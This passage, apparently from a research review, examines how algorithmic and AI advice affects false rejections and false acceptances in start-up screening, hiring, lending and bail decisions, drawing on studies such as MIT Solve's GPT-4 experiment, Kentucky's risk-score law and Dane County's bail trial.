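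Solve's rules offer a simpler explanation. A proposal must meet all five criteria to pass, so a rationale for rejection only has to convince the screener of one flaw, while a rationale for acceptance has to hold up on every criterion. Screeners could therefore follow rationales for rejection more often even if they had no negativity bias. Researchers could test this by changing the rule so that one outstanding strength was enough to pass a proposal. If screeners then followed rationales for acceptance more readily, the rule would be the likelier cause.

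### What the mouse clicks can show

Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions, excluding the one with Solve's own staff. They used the number of clicks on each proposal to measure how actively a screener examined it. On average, screeners who clicked more were more likely to fail the proposal. The odds of a pass were 18% lower when the number of clicks was about 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale).

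However, when GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria and provided a rationale, more clicking was associated with more overrides. Relative to the pattern among screeners without AI, the same increase in clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of a pass. The researchers suggest that these screeners doubted the rationale and looked for evidence against it.

For subjective failures, by contrast, more clicks went with more rejections when screeners saw the advice without reasons, again compared with screeners without AI. Lane and colleagues think these screeners searched the proposal to find out why GPT-4 had failed it, whereas those given a rationale felt less need to look.

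That interpretation is reasonable, but it complicates the claim that checking protects good proposals. Someone who starts by looking for flaws will probably find some, and the people who seem to have searched hardest for the reason behind a subjective "fail" agreed with it more often. In an interview for Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux likewise says that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually came to agree with them.

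Clicks are also an ambiguous measure. The researchers randomised the advice but not the clicking, so some screeners may have clicked more because they already disagreed with the advice. Others may have read the whole application carefully without clicking. And a click count cannot show whether an override was correct.

To find out whether rationales discourage useful checking, researchers need to compare productive overrides, which rescue a good proposal, with mistaken ones, which let a bad proposal through. Screeners overrode about 40% of "fail" recommendations without rationales and 35% with them. If 40 of every 100 "fail" recommendations were wrong and people chose what to override at random, productive overrides would fall from 16 to 14 and mistaken ones from 24 to 21 because people complied more. If productive overrides instead fell from 16 to 11 and mistaken ones stayed at 24, rationales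 would be making people worse at spotting GPT-4's errors. The 2026 abstract reports fewer productive overrides, which is consistent with both cases.

### A different panel, cut-off or model

The panel's standard affects which error looks more common. With rationales, screeners passed 57% of proposals. If the panel would have advanced 70%, false rejections must outnumber false acceptances by 13 per 100 decisions, but if it would have advanced only 40%, false acceptances must outnumber false rejections by 17. The comparison between conditions depends less on the panel's standard, because the same panel judged the same proposals in each condition.

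The small number of proposals is a greater concern. The pass rates suggest that GPT-4 failed about 17 of the 48 on subjective criteria, and the panel would have advanced only some of those. The finding on false rejections may therefore depend on around ten proposals, however many people judged each one. In 2025 the researchers also warned that rationales might filter out transformative ideas. This is even harder to test, because expert approval may be an especially poor guide to whether unusual projects will succeed.

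The researchers determined the share of "fail" advice when they set the 75% cut-off. "Pass" advice raised the pass rate by about 10 points, while "fail" advice lowered it by about 21 points without rationales and 27 with them. If people had responded the same way to a more lenient algorithm, they would have passed more proposals overall once fewer than about 30% of its recommendations were "fail". The 9-point rise in rejections therefore results from both GPT-4's strictness and how people use AI. A lower cut-off would also have produced fewer "fail" recommendations for rationales to support.

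MIT Solve has since used AI in its screening. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, it says it may adjust its thresholds to filter out weak applications automatically while still guarding against false rejections. It was not ready to use AI-generated rationales in feedback to applicants.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may give better advice about early-stage projects. In a forecasting tournament described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models ranked about 79% of pairs of ventures correctly, compared with 60% for the best human. The rankings were scored against how the ventures later fared, so the result doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. Simple combinations of human and AI judgments did not improve on the best model. If a screening model were that much better than its users, most of their overrides would be mistakes, and rationales that discouraged overrides might improve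 decisions.

But if 60 of 100 proposals deserved to advance, a model that ranked them perfectly and passed only the best 42, the same share GPT-4 passed, would still reject 18 good ones. A persuasive rationale for each rejection would make screeners less likely to overturn it.

### Other experiments on written explanations

Later experiments suggest that AI-written explanations often make people rely on advice more without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), a large behavioural experiment, people followed an AI's predictions somewhat more often when the predictions came with a narrative explanation. Their accuracy was about the same as with predictions alone, however persuasive the explanation was. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives might do harm. These findings fit the result at MIT Solve,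 at least for overall accuracy.

Explanations can be very helpful when readers are able to check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

| Help with LSAT questions | Followed correct AI answers | Avoided the AI's mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
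| Answer with its estimated probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with an AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers would have done better by copying all of them. People who saw AI-written explanations did much better than the AI alone, because they followed more of its correct answers and avoided more of its mistakes. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so readers may be able to spot a bad explanation. They have much less to check an explanation against when it concerns a subjective judgment about a start-up.

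The same research had a less favourable result on a different task, where people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when given an explanation and 37.5% when given only a probability, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper to report that the differences between the four kinds of help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

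People may also fail to use explanations that would help them. In Chan's experiment on loan decisions, participants saw an AI's assessment of a borrower's risk and could pay for an explanation, but some chose not to see one. A summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute gives the example of an applicant whom the AI labels high-risk because of a gap in employment. Suppose the lender knows that the applicant spent that time caring for a sick parent and has since returned to steady work. The explanation would show that the AI based its label on the gap, so the lender could sensibly disregard the label and avoid a false rejection. Without the explanation, the lender cannot rule out another cause, such as missed payments.

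Private knowledge of this kind makes an explanation more valuable, but participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for one after they received relevant private information. They were willing to pay more (23.7%) only when the experimenters guided them through the reasoning. Lenders who make the same mistake would turn down explanations when they could use them to correct the algorithm.

Chan's explanations helped because they identified what had caused the AI's label. GPT-4's rationales at MIT Solve were plausible arguments for its recommendations, but Lane and colleagues caution that such text does not show how the model reached those recommendations. A screener with private knowledge about a project could dispute the argument in a rationale, but could not be sure that the recommendation depended on that argument.

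## Live hiring and lending with algorithmic advice

A firm's new employees may do better after it starts using an algorithm only because the firm hires fewer applicants, so better hires do not prove that it rejects fewer suitable people. Researchers can show that wrongful rejections fell in a live trial by comparing the number of good hires, or shortlists of the same length, from equally good pools of applicants, or by giving rejected applicants a chance to succeed. Few trials use any of these methods. In several, the algorithm supplied new information about applicants or made the decision itself, rather than giving advice.

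### Interviewing people the screeners would have rejected

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a trial that gave interviews to some applicants whom human screeners would have rejected. A large company trained an algorithm on four years of CVs to predict which applicants for a software engineering job would receive an offer. The algorithm read the same CVs as the screeners and used text-mining methods older than today's language models. It gave about 800 of roughly 40,000 new applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 went straight to interview. Screeners decided about the other half, and about everyone below 10%, without seeing the algorithm's scores. The interviewers did not know how anyone had been selected.

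Of the applicants the algorithm favoured, screeners working alone interviewed about half and rejected 30%, and about a fifth withdrew. When applicants whom the screeners would have rejected got interviews, 37% passed and received an offer. About 400 applicants went straight to interview, so screeners would have turned away about 120 of them. About 44 of those would have been false rejections, judged by the firm's own interviews.

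The candidates the screeners would have missed were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners favoured. The unfinished March 2020 draft does not specify whether this is a relative difference, which would put the second group's pass rate at about 32%, or a gap of 14 percentage points, which would put it at 23%. The first group also accepted offers more often and wrote more code once hired. Many of them came from less famous universities or had no referral or previous experience.

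The firm made an offer to everyone who passed, so hiring one of these people did not mean rejecting someone else. The algorithm could only add interviews, so it could not cause a false rejection. Applicants above the 10% cut-off supplied about 30% of the firm's hires from this pool. If the firm had rejected everyone below that cut-off, it would have lost the other 70% or so.

The algorithm overruled the screeners in the main experiment, so the main result does not show the effect of advice. However, Cowgill also told screeners that the algorithm favoured certain candidates and asked whether they agreed. They approved 85% of these candidates, compared with 60% of similar candidates when they did not know the algorithm's choice. If the screeners had made the final decision, and 37% of the people they rejected would have passed, the advice would have reduced false rejections from about 15 to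 about 6 per 100 of these candidates. Advice might change real decisions less, because these candidates were getting an interview whatever the screeners answered. The screeners also saw no "reject" recommendations, so we cannot tell whether they would have followed those as readily.

An earlier trial by John Horton, *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations* (2017), also used an algorithm only to suggest candidates. An online marketplace for freelance work recommended workers whom employers could invite to apply, and the employers chose whom to hire. Employers with technical vacancies filled them about 20% more often when they received recommendations, with no evidence that they hired fewer of the other applicants. Some of these employers had probably been overlooking people they would have been happy to hire. But the fill rate does not measure how good the workers were, so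 it is not enough to determine whether an additional hire corrected a false rejection or was a new false acceptance.

### Giving recruiters an interview report

The recruitment platform micro1 uses a language model to interview applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. Recruiters receive a report that rates each required skill and gives an overall score. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this report with real vacancies for junior technical jobs. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

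In both experiments, recruiters drew up shortlists and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had seen AI reports. All recruiters had the CVs and a score for how well each CV matched the job.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Whether recruiters saw the AI report | Whether applicants had to take the AI interview |
| People randomised | 1,108 who had completed the interview | 34,493 applicants |
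| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the manager's interview, with AI reports | 46% | 54% |
| Passed the manager's interview, without AI reports | 29% | 34% |
| Difference in percentage points (standard error) | 17.5 (8.5) | 20.0 (11.8) |

(Finalists who missed the manager's interview count as failures.)

Experiment 1 provides good evidence about false rejections. The recruiters had a set number of places to fill, and random assignment should have given both groups of recruiters a similar share of suitable candidates, so if false acceptances fell, false rejections must have fallen too. For every 100 shortlist places, the report led recruiters to choose 17 or 18 fewer people who would fail the manager's interview, and to leave out 17 or 18 fewer who would pass it.

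The report seems to have helped skilled people with unimpressive CVs. CV scores clustered near the maximum, so they barely distinguished the top candidates. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with lower CV scores but better AI ratings. In Experiment 2, Aka and colleagues also compared applicants' ranks on the two scores. The third of applicants who rose most when ranked by AI rating instead of CV score had 2.7 years of experience on average, while the third who fell most had 5.6. The report also exposed false claims. About 21% of people who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had a skill.

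The difference between the 54% and 34% pass rates in Experiment 2 is weak evidence on its own. Each group had 35 finalists, so the difference is seven people (19 passes against 12). Randomly reshuffling the finalists between the groups produced a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences between the finalists raises the estimate to 26 percentage points and strengthens the evidence for it (p = 0.03).

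The two groups in Experiment 2 also differed greatly in size. The researchers sent 25,536 applicants to the AI interview and 8,957 to ordinary screening, but each group had 35 places. Finding 35 good people is easier among 25,000 applicants than among 9,000. In one of the researchers' simulations, this advantage alone raised the pass rate by 4.5 points, but in another it had no effect.

Three quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview, 19,133 people, did not complete it, and recruiters in practice ignored them. If they were as likely to be suitable as those who finished, the employer lost three quarters of its suitable applicants to the interview before a recruiter had chosen anyone. Aka and colleagues found that candidates' predicted chance of passing the interview did not explain who dropped out, once they accounted for CV score and other characteristics. Those who finished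 were more likely to have a new job five months later, even if they had failed the interview, which suggests that they were looking harder for work. Losing the others might matter more to an employer with 5,000 places to fill than to one with 35.

Recruiters in Experiment 2 also saw whether each person had met a fixed standard, which is close to a recommendation. Only 287 of the roughly 6,400 people who completed the interview met it. The standard required at least two years of experience, so a capable beginner could do well in the interview and still not meet it. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of new information, a strict label and a demanding application process.

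### Comparing AI scores with recruiters' scores

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes that people and AI make independently. They had both judge about 1,000 applicants for technology jobs, then followed all the applicants, including those whom neither would choose. The applicants had recorded answers to five interview questions, which professional recruiters scored without seeing the AI's scores. The AI scored written transcripts, using an older type of language model than those behind today's chatbots and a scoring model trained on over 125,000 interviews.

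A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. They estimated how much a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of each outcome:

| Outcome after a year | AI's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| In work, if previously unemployed | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

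The AI's scores predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiters' did, but neither set of scores was very accurate. Suppose 1,000 such people apply and an employer shortlists 250. About 440 applicants will have a new job within a year, so a random shortlist would include 110 of them. If scores follow a normal curve and the estimated effects are linear, recruiters' scores would raise that to about 122 and the AI's to about 132. Using the AI's scores instead of the recruiters' would therefore lead to about ten fewer wrongful acceptances and ten fewer wrongful rejections, but the shortlist would still leave out more than 300 people who go on to find new jobs.

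Finding a new job is also a rough measure of suitability. A strong candidate who already has a good job may have less reason to move than a weaker one. A more serious problem is that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work partly because its AI also scored them highly at other companies. That would overstate how well the AI predicted success.

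The AI and the recruiters would also have rejected different people. Men made up 63% of the top tenth by recruiters' scores and 42% by the AI's. The share from underrepresented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, was 30% by recruiters' scores and 42% by the AI's. Avery and colleagues found no sign that either kind of score predicted outcomes better for one sex or ethnic group than for another. The recruiters gave so many people the same score that their cut-off for the top tenth was the same as for the top quarter. An employer that wanted a shorter list would have needed another way to choose between the tied applicants, perhaps at random.

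As in Aka and colleagues' trial, many applicants never reached the assessment. Avery and colleagues randomly asked some applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, and 85% did. When others had to record an interview, 40% completed it. Even among applicants with CV scores in the top quarter, 89% confirmed their interest but only 40% completed the interview. A firm could therefore choose more accurately among the people it assesses and still miss more good applicants overall.

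### AI interviewers with human judges

In a much larger trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, without a recommendation from the AI. The trial tests a way of collecting information, so it cannot show whether people defer to an algorithm's advice.

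Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Across all applicants, job starts rose by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days rose by 17%, according to the trial's 2025 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Because the applicant pools were random, these counts are more useful for finding false rejections than the average quality of the people hired.

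For example, suppose human interviews lead to 50 hires from 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 50 stay for a month. With AI interviews, the same increases would give 59 hires, of whom about 47 stay. Judged by whether people stay for a month, false rejections fall by about seven and false acceptances rise from 10 to 12. The share of hires who stay barely changes, from 80% to 79%, so an employer that looked only at the quality of its hires would think the AI interviews had made no difference. The calculation assumes that the type of interview does not affect how long people stay.

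The AI interviews probably helped recruiters distinguish between applicants, because retention among those hired barely changed and Jabarian and Henkel found no fall in productivity. If recruiters had only become more lenient, we would expect the extra employees to be worse than the rest. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to AI interviewers being more consistent while still adapting their questions to each person.

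Letting applicants choose their interviewer can also change which errors a firm makes. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the same trial to model applicants choosing the format in which they expect to look better. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a firm that ignores what it could learn from this choice hires more people, both strong and weak. In the model, the firm therefore makes fewer false rejections and more false acceptances.

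### Overruling a job test or a credit score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service jobs. Applicants answered multiple-choice questions, an algorithm weighted the answers, and managers could overrule the result. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers who more often overruled the test hired employees who left sooner, even when choosing from similar applicant pools. Cowgill points out that some of the test's benefit may have come from asking applicants new questions, not from the algorithm's weighting of the answers.

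These results mainly concern wrongful acceptances, because the firms could not see how rejected applicants would have performed. They compare managers' average results, so some individual overrides may have been right.

In lending, people with more discretion over an algorithm's score have sometimes done better. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms that sell goods on credit. They randomly gave half of these firms a slider for adjusting the score, which let the firms use their own judgment to change how much credit the model recommended. According to Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, when firms departed from the recommendation, late payments later fell by more and customers placed larger orders.

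Fewer late payments point to fewer wrongful acceptances. Larger orders suggest that some reliable customers had been getting too little credit, which is a partial form of wrongful rejection. Neither measure shows how many customers received no credit but would have paid on time.

Lenders may have done better than hiring managers because they knew more. The firms in the slider trial made credit decisions every month, so they could learn from how a customer had paid before. A hiring manager may meet an applicant only once. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they used soft information, such as impressions that are hard to put into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

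The same company relied on people alone until 2020, then on AI alone until mid-2023, when it brought loan officers back to work with the AI, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Comparing these periods is a poor substitute for a trial, because the pandemic and other economic changes also affected who applied and who could repay. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a more direct test of how officers use advice. In this field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

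*Rise of the Machines* used a randomised trial of car loans to compare human underwriters with an algorithm that replaced them. The algorithm's loans had 6.8% lower default rates and produced 10.2% higher profits. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. A lender that was too strict would also have fewer defaults, so the researchers would need to compare repaid loans per 1,000 applicants to measure wrongful rejections.

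### One screening tool used by many employers

A suitable applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another. This helps less if both employers use the same screening tool. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to four employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them:

| | Employers make unrelated mistakes | Employers use an identical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 800 | 800 |
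| People rejected by all four | About 2 | 200 |
| People rejected by none | About 410 | 800 |

When all the employers use an identical tool, the same 200 people receive all the false rejections. No employer could discover this by checking its own decisions, because its false-rejection rate is the same in both columns.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the applicants played online games that the company pymetrics had designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, an algorithm compared the applicant's results with those of current employees and returned "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers made the final decision, but applicants the algorithm did not recommend were unlikely to get any human attention.

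The data cover 1,746 positions and 555 models, only 42 of which served more than one employer. The models still used much of the same information, because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Playing badly once could therefore affect every application a person made in that period.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation for any of them. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues also allowed for differences in rejection rates between positions and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

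These people may still have been employable. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, therefore overstates the problem when it says the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply". Applying more widely would help. In a simulation where people applied for a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated.

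The study did not test whether the rejected applicants were suitable, so it does not show that the repeated rejections were false. Good selectors would also reject some of the same people, because a person who lacks the skills for one job often lacks them for similar ones. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were no more common than chance would predict. But its designers had tried to make the invented applicants equally appealing, which left employers with fewer real differences to agree about, so the contrast is weaker evidence against the shared tool than it first appears.

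Repeated rejection may also affect some racial groups more than others. About 26% of applications from Black candidates and 15% from Asian candidates went to positions where the tool recommended applicants of their race at less than four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. A gap that large can prompt scrutiny under American employment guidelines. If the tool had recommended every group at the same rate in these positions, about 41,000 more applications would have moved forward. We cannot say how many of these were wrongly rejected without knowing how the applicants would have performed.

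A shared tool also makes false rejections harder to discover. When employers judge applicants differently, an applicant one firm rejects may succeed at another, and the first firm can learn from that. If every firm rejects the same person, nobody sees what that person could have done. Retraining the tool may not correct these errors either. Pymetrics used an employer's current staff as its examples of success, so people its recommendations had kept out would be missing from the next model's training examples.

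## Bail and child-protection decisions made with risk scores

In bail decisions, release counts as acceptance, and a wrongful rejection is a needless detention or demand for cash bail. Defendants who pay bail and go home fall between acceptance and rejection. The Kentucky and Dane County studies below count a demand for money as a rejection, while the study of a large mid-Atlantic city counts anyone who gets out as released.

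The tools in these studies are mostly simple checklists that assign points for facts such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Judges usually get the score and the recommendation together, so researchers can't easily tell which one changed a decision. Kentucky is an exception because its judges had the scores before they got the recommendations.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

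From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored defendants on twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two, and an earlier felony conviction added one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, an officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the points. The judge then decided on bail in a few minutes.

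On 8 June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people rated high risk, and it did not change the scoring. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law recommended much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

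In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to isolate the effect of the recommendation. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the initial 31%.

High-risk defendants are an imperfect comparison group, so Albright also compared people just on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with a pending case, earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug abuse and no verified local address scores 13. A defendant with the same record who also has no verified means of support scores 14. The two pose almost the same risk, but from June 2011 only the first received a recommendation for leniency.

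They also differed in other ways. The judge might hear "moderate" about one and "high" about the other, and people just above the cut-off more often had an earlier felony conviction. Because these differences existed before the law too, Albright subtracted the earlier gap in leniency from the later one:

| Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| After the law | 12.7 |
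| Before the law | 6.5 |
| Difference | 6.2 |

Judges granted lenient bail to about 16% of people with a score of 14. An increase of 6.2 percentage points is therefore a relative increase of nearly 40%, or about six more people in every hundred near the cut-off.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers could previously leave out, so part of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the word "moderate" for the first time. To estimate how often judges had heard the risk level before the law, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). After allowing for the other 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation itself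 between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This is the 30–40% increase reported in the April 2025 draft. McKay's article *Who decides?* (2025), which draws on a September 2024 draft, puts the effect of the law near the cut-off at 50%.

The lower end of that range is uncertain because Albright had under three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. If judges had been using the label in only half of cases, the same formulas would give a lower limit of about zero.

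Better evidence comes from people accused of misdemeanours who scored 0. A judge learns little from a "low risk" label on someone with a minor charge and no record. Yet only 66% of these defendants avoided money bail before the law. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points.

### Did the recommendation protect judges from blame?

Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame for releases that go wrong, because these are the mistakes people can see. A recommendation for leniency lets a judge share that blame with the legislature.

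In Albright's model, the judge demands money bail when

chance of trouble if released / chance that money bail leads to detention > cost of detaining / cost of a visible mistake

Suppose half of the people who receive money bail cannot pay it, and the judge dreads a visible mistake four times as much as detaining someone. The judge will then demand money from anyone with more than a 12.5% chance of causing trouble (0.5 × 1/4). If the recommendation halves the blame for a visible mistake, the threshold rises to 25%. The judge will now release a defendant with a 20% risk without demanding money, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

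In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an "accept" recommendation can also make a judge more lenient, but only if the judge worries about needlessly detaining someone against the advice. Albright's version seems more realistic for bail, because needless detentions are rarely discovered.

Some public statements fit the idea. Albright cites a report that New York judges often told the court they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man on low bail committed a deadly crime, a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

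The Kentucky data show that the recommendation affected judges' decisions beyond the information it provided about risk, but they don't show that it did so by reducing blame. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature recommended. They may have disliked having to give even a short reason for an override. Or they may have taken the law as a statement of how much risk the public would accept. Any of these would make decisions more lenient without changing how dangerous judges thought defendants were.

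The pattern across scores doesn't settle whether judges followed the recommendations because they offered protection from blame. Leniency rose by 14.8 points for defendants who scored 0 and by 10.1 points for those who scored 13. Protection from blame matters more when a mistake is more likely, so one might expect it to produce a larger effect among riskier defendants. A sense of duty, or the nuisance of giving a reason, would apply at every score. But the size of the effect also depends on how many defendants were close to the judge's threshold, which nobody can observe. Albright's April 2025 abstract says the results are consistent with recommendations "reducing [judges'] liability". The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website says only that they are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would also fit most of the other explanations.

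Albright mentions two other settings where recommendations seem to have affected decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that when officials miscalculated a recommended sentence, the error affected the sentence the judge imposed. David Hausman found in 2024 that the release rate in American immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed "release" recommendations from their risk tool. However, the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

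Albright measures judges' decisions but not what defendants did afterwards, so we can't count either kind of error from the study. If judges became more lenient without getting better at judging risk, false rejections should have fallen and false acceptances risen. For every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, about 15 more avoided money bail. If, for example, two of those 15 went on to cause trouble, the law removed 13 false rejections and added two false acceptances.

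Sparing defendants money bail also doesn't necessarily keep more of them out of jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This can be true even if Albright is right, because a defendant who would have paid bail goes home either way.

### When judges override the tool

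Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city and measured what released defendants did. They evaluated decisions by whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest if released.

In their data, judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those released got into trouble, making them wrongful acceptances. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 15 of the 100 would have got into trouble if judges had released everyone. So only one or two of the 17 people detained would have done so, and the other 15 or so were wrongful rejections. The estimate of 15 in 100 depends on extrapolating from lenient judges, but even at the top of its 95% confidence interval, more than 13 of the 17 would have caused no trouble.

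The judges were therefore detaining people who were less risky, on average, than those they released. Releasing everyone would have lowered the share of released defendants who got into trouble from 15.9% to 14.7%, although the number of incidents would have risen slightly.

Following the tool's ranking while releasing the same number of people would have lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points. This means about two fewer false acceptances per 100 cases and, because the number of releases is fixed, about two fewer false rejections. In this comparison, 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. These figures describe each judge's overall record, not the share of overrides that were mistakes.

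Judges might have had good reasons that this benchmark leaves out, such as caring more about violence than about missed court dates. So Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison with offences weighted by their harm to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. When the researchers avoided extrapolating beyond the most lenient judge, the figure was at least 87%. The 90% estimate is unchanged in the journal version of the paper.

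The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others but differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. They were also more likely to set release conditions that addressed a defendant's problems, such as drug treatment. The weaker judges demanded money bail about 10 percentage points more often from defendants with similar risk scores. They were also more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted trouble well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference.

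After judges heard the case of a defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The drop came from the weaker judges. Misconduct rates among released defendants did not detectably change, so the extra detentions probably included many false rejections.

Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests it could also be fear of blame, since a shocking crime by someone on release draws attention to lenient judges. The court records cannot show which explanation is right, because judges do not write down their estimates of the risk.

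### Judges facing re-election

Elections can also be used to test whether public scrutiny affects how judges use advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares judges before and after a competitive partisan election with colleagues who were not on the ballot. The sample covers 38,953 bail hearings held by 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Of these judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017.

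Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. This is consistent with fear of blame, since releasing someone against a "detain" recommendation is politically riskier when voters are about to judge the decision. The effect is the opposite of the one in Kentucky because here the recommendation was to detain.

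Judges who were candidates might have become tougher on high-risk defendants even without a recommendation. The comparison cannot rule this out because every judge in the study had the tool. The Kentucky study includes cases with and without a recommendation but no comparable change in scrutiny, so neither study fully isolates the effect of blame.

Rates of misconduct changed little around the election. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this scrutiny did not lead judges to use the tool more effectively. If the extra detentions prevented almost no misconduct, most of them were false rejections. But a modest benefit would be hard to detect, because high-risk defendants made up only a fifth of the cases. If judges detained ten more of every 100 such defendants, and three of those ten would otherwise have committed misconduct, misconduct would fall by only 0.6 incidents per 100 cases.

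### A randomised trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial tested whether the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation improves a judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, using interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Their main benchmark is whether the arrested person would commit a new crime if released without cash bail.

The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but neither kind of error changed significantly. The trial cannot reveal total error rates, but it can compare the different ways of deciding:

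| Comparison | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with advice, compared with judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Tool alone, compared with judge alone | Substantially more | No clear difference |
| Llama 3 alone, compared with judge alone | Substantially more | No clear difference |

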